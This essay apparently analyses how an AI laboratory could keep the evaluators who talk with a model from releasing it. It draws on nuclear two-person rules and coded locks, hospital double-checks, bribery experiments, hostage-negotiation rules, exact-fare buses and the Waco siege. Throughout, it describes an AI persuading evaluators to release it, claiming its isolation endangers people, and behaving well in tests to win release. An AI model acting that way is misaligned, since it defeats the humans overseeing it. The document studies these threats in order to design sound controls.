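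Researchers can't fill these gaps by multiplying results from separate studies. Suppose one study found that an AI's arguments persuade half of evaluators, and another found that the same arguments persuade 40% of key holders who read them in a summary. If success with one were unrelated to success with the other, the AI would persuade both 20% of the time. If every argument that worked on a key holder also worked on the evaluator, it would persuade both 40% of the time, and the evaluator would have added no protection. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to track the same arguments from the evaluator to the key holder.

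## Two-person rules and coded locks: nuclear practice and measured results

For more than sixty years, the United States has tried to keep the people who handle its nuclear weapons from being able to use them on their own. Its rules are among the most detailed examples of the separation an AI laboratory would need, although their designers were guarding against thieves, rogue officers and unreliable allies.

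Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish the legal and political authority to use a nuclear weapon from the physical ability to use it. Most nuclear-armed countries place the authority much higher in the chain of command than the ability. In the United States, only the president can order the use of a nuclear weapon, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024).

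The president needs many other people to carry out a launch order and has no button to launch the weapons himself. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* describes the steps. The president contacts a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code printed on a card. Officers there turn his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If they match, missile crews unlock the missiles and turn their launch keys together. In the silos, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

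| Who | What they can do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Handling and maintenance crews | Move, repair and guard the weapon, in teams of at least two | The unlock code and any authority to use the weapon |
| US custodians at allied bases | Keep the weapon, and hand it over on a valid order | The authority to order its use |
| Command centre | Check the president's identity and send the order and codes | The authority to order a strike |
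| Launch crews | Check that the order is genuine and carry it out | The unlock codes, until the order arrives |
| President | Order a strike | The physical means to carry it out |

### What a second person prevents

The US Air Force (2020) uses a two-person rule to stop anyone acting alone from doing something wrong or unauthorised to a weapon. It designates "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical part of one. Anyone who discovers that a lone person had the opportunity to tamper must report it, even if nothing happened.

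The two-person rule requires both members of the team to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a mistake promptly, so having a second person in the room is not enough. The vetter in the chemistry laboratory would not meet this requirement, because they could check the report's numbers but not its judgements.

Some other Air Force rules come close to separating roles. The people who control entry to a no-lone zone may not form a two-person team with the people inside it. During some maintenance work, two combination locks secure a door, and no member of the team may know both combinations. The Department of Defense also has a rule that people with access to secret information about how to bypass a weapon's protections may not join a two-person team that could reach a weapon. A laboratory could similarly bar engineers who know how to defeat its network controls from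 serving as evaluators, since an evaluator persuaded by the AI could use that knowledge to release it without a key holder.

These rules reduce risk without eliminating it. In *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the Air Force described the two-person rule as ensuring that a lone individual cannot perform an unauthorised act. In 2020, it described the rule more modestly, as minimising and detecting opportunities for such acts. The Department of Defense likewise defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, without absolute assurance against it.

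Any rule that needs two keys can fail if the two people holding them agree to misuse them, or if someone forces them to cooperate, as has happened to bank employees who each held half of the access to a vault.

### What a coded lock adds

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents the people who have a nuclear weapon from arming it without a code from higher authority. Unlike a two-person rule, it protects against all of those people agreeing to use the weapon.

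The United States developed these locks largely because of its weapons in Europe. Around 1960, an American inspection team found allied aircraft ready on runways with foreign pilots in the cockpits and working American nuclear bombs on board. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked how he would stop a pilot who decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

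In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those the United States had yet to send. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered weapons assigned to American forces as well as to allied ones, so Kennedy was not relying on the nationality or loyalty of the people near the weapons. A laboratory should likewise deny all its evaluators the ability to release an AI, including those it trusts most.

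Fitting the locks took much longer than ordering them. During an armed dispute between two NATO members in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks. According to Knight-Boyle, the Department of Defense did not finish installing a coded control device on submarines until 1997. The device removed the crews' technical ability to launch their missiles without contact with higher command. Until then, the president's exclusive authority over those missiles depended partly on the crews' obedience.

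Many laboratories are probably in the same position as the submarines. Their rules may allow only two managers to connect a model to the internet, even though a dozen engineers have passwords that let them do it. The equivalent of a PAL would be a technical control that no evaluator or engineer can unlock without credentials from the key holders.

Even a good lock mainly delays unauthorised use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that permissive action links (PALs) "delay" deliberate unauthorised attempts to set off a weapon, while other systems detect tampering and disable critical parts. Some PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A similar limit would be useful in a laboratory, where an AI or its supporters could keep asking for its release. If each request had an independent 4% chance of winning approval for an unsafe model, ten requests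 would have a 34% chance of winning at least one approval. The laboratory could limit the number of requests, or require new test results before anyone submits another.

### The Minuteman zeros

A lock also protects nothing if everybody knows the code. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's land-based missiles, had quietly set their unlock codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He said the launch checklist even required crews to make sure that the panel showed only zeros. By his account, the generals worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the lock delaying an authorised one.

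The Air Force disputes this, and told Congress in 2014 that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair had used the equipment himself, while the Air Force had access to records but also a reputation to protect. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for these missiles until a feasibility study was ready. That does not show what the codes were a decade later, and it would be unwise to rest an argument on either version.

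The motive Blair described is believable even if he was wrong about the zeros. Lewis and Tertrais discuss what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. People who care mostly about "always" will see a lock as an obstacle. In an AI laboratory, they would be the engineers who need the model online by Monday and share the key holder's password to save time.

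### Two channels for one weapon

NATO's arrangement for American weapons on allied aircraft is the closest nuclear equivalent to separating evaluators from key holders. The allied unit has the aircraft and pilot, and an American unit has custody of the bomb. Under the procedure the Department of Defense described in 1996, NATO commanders sent the allied unit authority for the mission, and American commanders separately sent the American unit authority to transfer and release the weapon. The American unit handed over the bomb only after valid orders had arrived through both channels.

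So a forged order, or a rogue commander in one of the two chains, would not have been enough to put a usable weapon on an allied aircraft. The Department replaced the 1996 manual in 2014, so details may have changed. US Air Force safety rules still require Americans to keep custody of the weapons until a valid order permits the transfer.

The same rules let crews depart from most procedures in an emergency, but not from this requirement or the ban on using a weapon without an authenticated order. That is a sensible precaution for a laboratory too, because a manipulative AI might claim there is an emergency. The chemistry model argued that its isolation was a danger. If the laboratory's rules let staff connect a model at once when isolation endangers people, an evaluator who believed that argument could release the model in good conscience without asking the key holders. The laboratory should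 decide in advance which rules staff must follow even in an emergency.

It could also copy the two channels. The evaluators would send their report through the vetter, and the engineers who run the test machines would send the raw results straight to the key holders, who would refuse release if the two did not match. The key holders would then have a chance to notice if an evaluator left out a failed test. The second channel would not help if the AI had behaved well throughout the tests in order to be released, because both channels would then carry the same misleading results.

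### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering was training to launch Minuteman missiles when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training, said he did not need to know the answer, and eventually discharged him. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum tells the story in *How the End Begins* (2011).

Hering had found the limit of the codes, which let a crew confirm that an order is genuine but not that it is wise or even lawful. Knight-Boyle points out that by the time an order reaches an underground launch centre, the officers there have almost no information about why the president gave it. They have to presume that their superiors did their jobs properly. The military built this chain of trust deliberately, because a crew that stopped to debate each order would undermine the threat of retaliation.

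The rules for launching make it hard for a few doubters to stop an order. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. If each crew independently had a 30% chance of refusing an order that seemed mad, the chance that at least two crews would obey would be about 97%.

Requiring two crews protects well against a rogue crew. If each crew had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting an unauthorised launch, and again acted independently, two or more would attempt it only about once in 100,000 cases, and they would still need the codes. The same voting rule therefore makes an unauthorised launch very unlikely while keeping an authorised one nearly certain.

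A laboratory has reason to want a different arrangement, because it can usually wait. If it appointed five key holders and let any two approve a release, an enthusiastic evaluator could go from one to the next until two agreed. If each holder had a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and they decided independently, the chance that at least two would approve it would be about 26%. If the laboratory instead named two key holders and required both to approve, the chance would be 4%.

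### The president's decision

The president, at the top of the nuclear chain, can order a strike without consulting anyone and even if every adviser objects. Wellerstein (2019) explains in *NC3 Decision Making* that the defence secretary, whom many people had thought a necessary link, mainly advises on nuclear use and that a determined president could bypass him.

Other people could still obstruct a launch. The officers at the command centre know much more about the situation than a launch crew, and the law obliges them to refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know what was happening and why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime.

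But these people would be deciding under great pressure, with no established procedure for a president who insists. In 1974, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried by President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, made a similar request in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle notes that the officers would have had no duty to comply with either man. A laboratory should therefore not count on a worried colleague to step in as a substitute for a formal second key holder.

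The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. Experts estimate that a president who learned of an incoming attack would have less than ten minutes to decide. Wellerstein also argues that an enemy might be tempted to disable a more complicated procedure by eliminating one of the people whose consent it required. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard countries with collective decisions as less credible. They suggest that Congress could require the president to consult three senior officials when time permits, without giving them a veto.

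None of this justifies letting one person release an AI. A company may lose sales by delaying a release, but hardly any release has to happen within ten minutes. A laboratory can therefore give its second key holder a real veto, which nobody around the president has over a nuclear launch.

### Who prepares the choice

Presidents also depend on the information other people give them. Harry Truman first learned of the atomic bomb project after he became president in April 1945. At a 45-minute meeting that month, he read a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, who directed the project. Knight-Boyle recounts that Groves presented the bomb in the opening sentence as a weapon that should help win the war sooner and save American lives. Groves wrote later in the memorandum that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", and that the first members of a specially trained bomber group were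 about to leave for their overseas base.

Some historians conclude that Truman never really decided to use the bomb but inherited the assumption that the United States would. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to drop it, which went out in July. Truman could have stopped the bombings, and he welcomed the first one, but he had learned about the decision from someone who treated it as already made. On 10 August, after the second bomb, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit authority.

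In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Truman had formal authority from the start, but much of the real authority lay with the people who wrote his briefings. A key holder could easily end up in the same position. If the vetted summary opens with the benefits of connecting the model and mentions that engineers have already booked the network equipment for Thursday, refusing will feel like cancelling a plan. The summary should cover the case against release at least as fully as the case for it.

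Today's presidents choose from a prepared list of strike options. The original war plans were so dense that President Carter complained, and the military reduced them to a simpler set that a former aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president can reject the whole list and ask for something else, but planners need time to develop a new option and lawyers to review it. Whoever writes the list therefore has considerable influence in a crisis. A laboratory's key holders likewise need partial measures on their list, such as connecting the model to one database for a week.

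### Where the comparison breaks down

Two-person rules and PALs are designed to deal with people who already have bad intentions or make mistakes, on the assumption that guarding a weapon does not gradually change the guards' opinion of it. A warhead cannot befriend the maintenance crew, learn what worries them or suggest that its lock is a safety hazard. An evaluator's job, however, is to form an opinion of an AI, and that opinion is supposed to change with experience.

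Nobody asks a nuclear weapon's crew whether to use it, and the president's information comes mostly from other sources, such as satellites, intelligence agencies and advisers. But the key holders for an AI learn about it largely from the evaluators who have been talking with it. Nuclear practice therefore supports denying evaluators the power to release an AI, but gives much less support to the idea that key holders will judge the evaluators' report well.

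The checks also differ in kind. A launch officer checks whether two strings of characters match, and two officers who do this separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. A key holder deciding whether a model is safe to connect has no sealed card to check against and must use judgement. Nuclear rules cannot show whether a second person helps with such a judgement, but researchers have studied second checks in other settings.

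### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, particularly to children. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) examined how well this works at a children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer then looked for errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records, without knowing how the nurses had checked each dose.

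The researchers distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse tells the other something that could influence the result, such as "this is 5 millilitres, can you check it?" In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer.

| Type of check, where hospital policy required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
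| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses double-checked more than 90% of the doses that required it, but they almost never did so independently. Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 21% higher). Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

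Double-checking was associated with a clearer benefit for doses where it was optional. Nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of those doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. They may have paid more attention to a check they chose to do. More careful nurses may also have asked for more checks, since nobody assigned the checks at random. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show how well independent checking works.

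Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, including Westbrook, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent.

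A second nurse can help in some circumstances. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted errors in a simulated emergency involving 43 pairs of nurses. When the medicine was in the wrong vial, 54% of nurses in the single-check group noticed, compared with 100% in the double-check group. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% noticed in the single-check group and 33% in the double-check group. The trial was small, so the estimates are very uncertain, especially for the dose error, where the difference could be due to chance.

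Still, the pattern makes sense, because a checker can spot a wrong label by looking at it but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose. A misjudged AI is more like the wrong dose. To catch the error, the key holder would have to reason through the evidence again, and could easily rely on the evaluator's report instead.

If a laboratory's vetted summary begins with the evaluators' recommendation, every key holder's check is primed. The laboratory may not notice, because its records will show that two people reviewed and signed each release, just as the hospital's records would have shown that its nurses were following policy. To test whether the reviews work, the laboratory could occasionally include a practice report with a known error among the real ones and count how often the vetter and key holders catch it. It would have to make sure that nobody could act on an approval of a practice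 report.

### Two officials and one bribe

A nurse has no reason to want an error to go through. Businesses and governments also use a second person to guard against corruption, through a "four-eyes" rule that two people must approve a decision. Economists test the rule with bribery games played for real money, in which one player can offer a payment to another who acts as an official. The official can take the money and return the favour at other people's expense.

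*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora 2011) used a corruption game to compare officials who decided alone with officials who decided in pairs. The pairs were more corrupt. They could send each other messages before deciding, and an analysis of the messages showed that the wish to earn more tended to prevail, with the second official more often going along with corruption than restraining it.

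Weisel and Shalvi (2015) also found, in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, that people lied more in pairs than alone. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported as well. Both earned money if the numbers matched. Honest players would have matched about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match more than 80% of the time, roughly 1.5 times as often as people who rolled and reported both numbers alone. Pairs lied less when the two players did not gain equally from a match.

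These games involved small sums, and the players were not people a laboratory would choose as key holders. Taking a bribe is also different from sincerely coming to believe that an AI is safe. The results are mainly relevant to ordinary temptations inside a company. If the evaluators and the key holders all receive a bonus when the model goes on sale, each group has a reason to accept the other's favourable judgement, even if nobody proposes anything improper. The key holders' pay should therefore not depend on the release, even if the evaluators' pay does.

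The players in Schikora's pairs also decided together, which is another reason to have key holders record their judgements before they confer. The laboratory might then let them change a vote, but only from approval to refusal, so that they can still talk each other out of a mistaken approval.

### Why more guards can mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan offered an explanation that fits both the hospital and the bribery results. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he described three ways that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure.

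Redundant checks can fail through what Sagan called social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work, like the co-owners in Aghion and Tirole's model. A nurse who knows that a colleague has already calculated the dose has less reason to calculate it again, and the colleague may have been less careful because a second check was coming. Two such checks can therefore be less reliable than a single check by someone who takes full responsibility for it.

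Extra protection can also lead an organisation to take greater risks, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Sagan called this overcompensation, and it resembles the complacency that worried participants on LessWrong. A laboratory that trusts its separated roles might let evaluators talk with a more dangerous model, or for longer, than it would with a single gatekeeper.

The remaining problem is that each guard added to prevent theft might be a thief. Suppose that 1 guard in 500 would help steal nuclear material, and that any guard could do so alone. A site with five guards would have about a 1% chance of employing such a person, and a site with fifty would have nearly a 10% chance.

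Whether this happens in a laboratory depends on what the added person can do alone. A third key holder whose approval is required cannot release the model without the others, so the main drawbacks are shirking and delay. A third evaluator gives the AI another chance to get its case to the key holders, unless the key holders refuse release whenever the evaluators disagree.

All three problems are weaker when the added person is responsible for something nobody else is doing, so Sagan's argument does not mean that one guard is always best. A second nurse who calculates the dose from the prescription, without seeing the first nurse's answer, cannot leave the calculation to the first. Similarly, a key holder who has to explain in writing why three particular tests failed cannot leave the review to the evaluators, but one who only adds a signature below theirs can.

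Nuclear early-warning equipment is a good example of this because it compares two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars detect the missile in flight. Something that deceives an infrared camera usually won't deceive a radar, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than agreement between two cameras. The drawback is that the radars may not detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch, and a president might decide before then.

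A laboratory with more time could do the same by having one team question the model and another examine its internal workings without reading anything it wrote. Researchers cannot yet interpret those workings reliably enough for the second team to certify that a model is safe. But any doubts the second team had would give the key holders a reason to refuse to release the model, and the model's arguments would not have influenced those doubts.

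## Institutions in which the person who listens may not decide

Unlike warheads, hostage-takers and robbers can argue, plead and threaten. The institutions that deal with them have had to decide how much power to give the person who must listen.

Hostage negotiators have a maxim that negotiators do not command and commanders do not negotiate. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons' rules, *Hostage Situation Management* (1996), include both parts. Negotiators may not decide anything and only carry messages between the hostage-takers and the command centre. The warden, who runs the prison, ordinarily takes no direct part in the talks.

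A hostage negotiator who could grant a demand would have to keep refusing it in person to someone who might kill a hostage. A negotiator without that authority can truthfully promise to ask, which uses up time and leaves the refusal to someone else. Schelling made this point about agents with limited authority. Long, sympathetic conversations may also change how the negotiator sees the hostage-taker, and a changed view does less harm if the negotiator cannot act on it.

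A commander who negotiated directly would lose the excuse for delay and become the person to persuade. Commanders can still be tempted to do this. In 1993, about a week into the FBI's siege of a religious group near Waco, Texas, FBI director William Sessions telephoned a local lawyer who had once represented the group's leader. The lawyer offered to introduce Sessions to the leader by phone. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas*, Sessions's deputy advised against using the lawyer, partly because it would draw the director into the operation and might impair his objectivity.

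The prison rules also forbid negotiating over four demands: the captors' release from custody, weapons, an exchange of hostages, and immunity from prosecution. An AI laboratory can't copy this completely, because evaluators talk with a model largely so that somebody else can decide whether to release it. Prison negotiators talk to end a crisis, and nobody will use their conversations to judge whether the prisoner deserves to go free.

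### A captive warden

Under the same rules, staff taken hostage lose all authority, whatever their position, and other staff must disregard their orders. If prisoners seize the warden and make him order an officer to open the gate, the officer must keep it shut. Under an Oregon state prison policy, hostages also have no authority to give orders.

If hostages lose their authority whatever their rank, prisoners gain no power of command by capturing someone senior. Without this rule, a warden would be a far more useful captive than a cook, because prisoners could frighten him into opening the gate. The rule also protects the warden, who can say whatever his captors demand without endangering anyone else. Prisoners can still threaten to kill him, and the people outside may give way to save him.

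Officers who follow this rule don't have to work out whether the warden is terrified, has come to sympathise with the prisoners or has thought of a good reason to open the gate. A laboratory could adopt the same rule, since it cannot reliably distinguish a sound judgement about an AI from one that the AI has manipulated. Any key holder who talked with the model would lose their vote on its release, and a deputy named in advance would take over. The rule should cover the chief executive, who may well want a private demonstration and would be hard for a junior engineer to refuse.

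Nobody can see that a manager has been persuaded the way they can see that a warden is a hostage, so the laboratory would have to remove the authority to release the AI from any manager who had talked with it. That is simple for a new model on an isolated machine, but much harder if managers already use a closely related model to draft their emails.

The rule also can't fully apply to evaluators, because key holders who disregarded all their recommendations would have no reason to employ them. The laboratory might consider evaluators' warnings but ignore their recommendations to release. Key holders would then look for an absence of warnings, and an evaluator whom the AI had won over could simply report no faults.

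### Bus drivers who could not reach the money

Robbery and assault of American bus drivers increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*. Drivers were easy targets because they carried cash to give change. In Washington, D.C., many carried $100, and some carried $175 at night.

On 17 May 1968, a robber shot and killed John Earl Talley, a Washington bus driver, on a night with six other bus robberies. Drivers then refused to carry change at night. The bus company offered to limit the cash to $10, but the president of the drivers' international union replied that a driver shot for $10 is no less dead than one robbed of $175. On 11 June, the city began a trial in which fares went into a locked box that the driver could not open. Passengers who overpaid received scrip, a coupon they could exchange for cash at the company's offices. The trial ran only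 from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. until 4 August, when it began running around the clock.

Other cities soon required exact fares, 34 of them by the end of August 1969, according to *Crime on the Bus*. The Washington figures below come from the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Commission's *The Scrip System of the D.C. Transit System* (1970). The others come from Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson's *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* (1974), which took the 15-city average from a Stanford Research Institute study.

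| Place | Robberies before | Robberies after |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 479 in the year to April 1968 | 4 linked to the bus system during the trial, June to October 1968 |
| New York | 67 a month at the peak, just before the change | 7 or fewer in every month |
| 15 cities | Average over one to six months | 98% fewer a month, on average |

Some of this fall might have happened anyway. Several cities acted after a murder or a wave of robberies, and an unusually bad few months are often followed by better ones. But that could hardly explain an average drop of 98% in 15 cities.

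In Washington, the robberies stopped more than three weeks before the trial began. After the night of Talley's murder, nobody robbed a driver until 29 July. Night buses ran little or not at all for part of that time, which explains some of the gap. But a company official said that at least as many robberies happened by day as by night, and at the rate of early 1968, about 60 daytime robberies would have been normal in that period. The locked boxes can't explain why there were none, because drivers on daytime routes went on selling tokens and giving change until August.

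Robbers may have heard that drivers no longer carried cash and paid no attention to which hours this applied to. Chaiken and colleagues found something similar on New York's subway, where the city put police on nearly every train and in nearly every station between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. from April 1965. Robberies of the transit authority, mostly at token booths, fell from 23 to 3 a quarter during those hours and from 22 to 2 during the rest of the day, when there were no extra police. Chaiken and colleagues called this a "phantom effect" and estimated that it lasted about eight months, until robbers noticed that daytime policing had not changed. Extra police attention and the arrest of four suspects in Talley's murder may also have discouraged robbers in Washington.

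Robberies on New York's buses stayed low for much longer than eight months, so a phantom effect probably doesn't explain the drop. Robbers most likely stopped because the cash really was out of reach. A laboratory might deter some attempts at persuasion by falsely telling an AI that its evaluators cannot release it, but it is safer to make the claim true, because an AI that tested a false claim could find out.

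Some robbers moved from the buses to the subway. Subway robberies in New York had been rising at 46% a year before exact fares and rose at 92% a year afterwards. Chaiken and colleagues argue that the buses had earlier drawn robbers away from the subway, so part of the later increase was a return to the long-term trend. The rise in subway robberies was only a fraction of the fall on the buses, and it is unclear what became of the other robbers.

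Washington's money also moved elsewhere. Shops, banks and libraries began to sell bus tokens, and librarians complained that this advertised to thieves that they had money worth stealing. In September 1968, robbers took $1,400 from two bus company employees who had collected it from a liquor store that sold tokens. A laboratory that takes the power to release an AI away from its evaluators should similarly expect the AI, or people who support it, to turn to whoever now has that power.

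Several people wrote to the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Commission to propose that passengers be able to spend scrip on later bus rides. The commission considered this impracticable because it thought scrip would then be as good as cash, which would put drivers back in danger. Similarly, an evaluator's recommendation is as good as a release if key holders approve every recommendation they receive.

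### Fifty-one days at Waco

The siege near Waco shows what can go wrong when the people in command don't accept what their listeners tell them. It began on 28 February 1993, after federal firearms agents tried to search the home of the Branch Davidians, a religious group led by David Koresh. Four agents and an unknown number of Davidians died in the gun battle that followed. The FBI took over and surrounded the building. On 19 April it pumped in tear gas, a fire broke out, and more than seventy people died, including Koresh. The official reviews that year concluded that people inside had set the fire.

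The FBI used 25 negotiators, who worked in shifts. On each shift, one person talked on the phone, a second coached the first, a third kept the log and the tapes, and a fourth wrote the situation report. A team leader told the commander, Jeffrey Jamar, about anything important. Jamar reported to FBI headquarters, which kept the attorney general informed. A laboratory could divide the work in a similar way, with one evaluator questioning the model and another person describing the conversation to others.

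By 22 March, 34 people had left. Koresh had preached to the negotiators at length and broken promises to them, but he had not talked the FBI into ending the siege. The negotiators complained mainly about their own side. On 12 March, after two people came out, Jamar had the electricity cut off over their objections. He wanted the Davidians to feel the same cold as his agents outside, and to see that Koresh was not in full control. Koresh's deputy said he had been thinking of leaving but changed his mind because of the power cut. Nobody else came out for seven days. On 21 March, after seven more people had left, the FBI again went against the negotiators' advice and bulldozed the group's vehicles.

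Some negotiators believed the Davidians concluded from this that the negotiators had no influence over the people in charge. Lacking influence is a different problem from lacking authority. A hostage-taker may talk for days to a negotiator who has to ask permission, but has little reason to talk to one whose superiors never listen. Similarly, an AI might stop reporting faults in its own restrictions if its reports to the evaluators never led to repairs.

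Information also failed to reach the agents around the building. They had spotted a .50-calibre gun in a window and were glad to know where it was. The negotiators, thinking this would make everyone safer, told the Davidians to move it, and the agents no longer knew where it was aimed. Jamar said he had listened to all sides and knew of no failure of communication, but the negotiators said the first joint strategy meeting took place on 22 March, more than three weeks into the siege.

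*Report and Recommendations Concerning the Handling of Incidents* (Stone, 1993), a psychiatrist's critical review for the Justice Department, describes a subtler failure. In early March, FBI behavioural experts warned in writing that increasing the pressure could cost lives. Soon afterwards, they sent the opposite advice. When Stone asked one of them why, he said they had written it only because people had been dissatisfied with their earlier recommendations. NASA has lost engineers' warnings on the way up, but here the experts changed their own advice before sending it. A vetter might have caught the change by comparing the later memo with the experts' notes, but would not have caught it by only checking the memo for errors.

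The attorney general, Janet Reno, had to approve the plan to use tear gas. *Evaluation of the Handling of the Branch Davidian Stand-off in Waco, Texas* (Dennis, 1993), a review written for the same department, concluded that the FBI had briefed her adequately. She had consulted military officers and medical experts, and on 15 April her associate telephoned a lead negotiator to ask whether more talking would help. The call convinced him that the negotiators saw no further hope, and neither he nor Reno knew of anyone who disagreed with the plan.

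Telephoning the negotiator was a sensible way to check what the FBI had told them, but the call came on the 47th day and reached only one person. Stone found it unclear whether anyone had told Reno that the FBI had overridden its own experts, or that negotiators had believed they could get more people out. By then, one agent told him, the FBI thought it had "three options - gas, gas, and gas". The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Investigation into the Activities of Federal Law Enforcement Agencies* (1996) also describes a "breakthrough" over a surrender plan in a letter from Koresh. It reached Jamar, but nobody passed it up the chain of command. Jamar had reason to doubt Koresh, who had already broken a promise to come out, but Reno should have had the chance to weigh the new promise herself.

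It is uncertain whether better listening would have saved lives. CBS News' *FBI Gave Up On Waco* reports that Gary Noesner, who coordinated the negotiators for the first half of the siege, told investigators their approach had been working until aggressive tactics undercut it. Stone thought the pressure might have provoked Koresh to order a mass suicide. Dennis doubted that more people would have left, given how completely they obeyed Koresh. On 22 March the negotiators themselves had proposed increasing the stress in stages, with tear gas as a last step, though they still thought the prospects of a peaceful end were good. A later inquiry by Danforth (2000), *Interim Report to the Deputy Attorney General Concerning the 1993 Confrontation*, was not meant to settle the question, because it set out to examine bad acts by officials rather than bad judgement.

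Even Dennis, who thought the decision reasonable, recommended regular joint meetings in future sieges. A laboratory should also make sure dissenting evaluators can reach the key holders from the first week, before other people's decisions have left only one option.

### The case for hearing before deciding

American law has a principle that seems to forbid separating the person who listens from the person who decides. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes stated it in *Morgan v. United States* (1936): "The one who decides must hear." The case concerned an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that set the maximum rates livestock brokers at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. An examiner took the evidence, an acting secretary heard the oral arguments, and the Secretary signed the order. The brokers alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told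 him. The Supreme Court ruled that if this was true, the brokers had not had the full hearing that the law required.

Hughes required the officer who decides to personally "consider and appraise the evidence", but the Secretary didn't have to be in the room when it was given. An examiner could take the evidence, competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the brokers could make their arguments in writing. By this standard, a laboratory may employ a vetter, and its key holders need never meet the AI, but they would break the rule if they signed after reading only the evaluators' verdict.

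One reason for the principle is accuracy, since someone who examines the evidence can notice and ask about a gap that a summary hides. At Waco, Reno might have asked different questions if she had read the experts' early memos. A skilled manipulator only partly weakens this reason. Hearing the manipulator's argument may make the decision worse, but reading a list of failed tests should still improve it.

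A serious objection to this is that courts deal with skilled persuaders every day. The brokers had lawyers whose job was to win. The judge still hears such people directly, and is protected because an opponent can answer them, each side can question the other's witnesses, and a higher court can review the record. On this view, a laboratory should let the AI argue before the key holders and appoint somebody to argue against it.

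That would work well if the two sides were about equally able. But in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters shifted opinions less than AI systems did, so a human opponent might often lose despite having the better case. Another AI might do better if it did not share the first one's faults. Courts also shield their decision makers more than the reply suggests. An American trial judge can keep evidence from a jury if it is likely to mislead them far more than inform them, and a judge generally may not discuss a case privately with one side. A laboratory would be following the same practice if it kept its key holders out of private conversation with the AI.

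A second reason is fairness to the party whose interests are at stake. The brokers stood to lose income, and they were entitled to have the person with power over it consider their case. Whether an AI has interests that would entitle it to the same is disputed. If it does, the chance that it is dishonest would not cancel its claim to a hearing, since courts hear dishonest people too. The laboratory could let it submit one short written statement, which the key holders would read only after recording a judgement on the test results.

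Full legal fairness would require more. When the brokers' case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the Court struck down the order because the brokers had never had a proper chance to learn the government's claims and answer them. An AI with the same right would learn exactly what worried the key holders. It would be safer to give this right instead to the people who want to use the model. In the chemistry laboratory, the chemists could read the objections to connecting the model and use the test logs to answer them.

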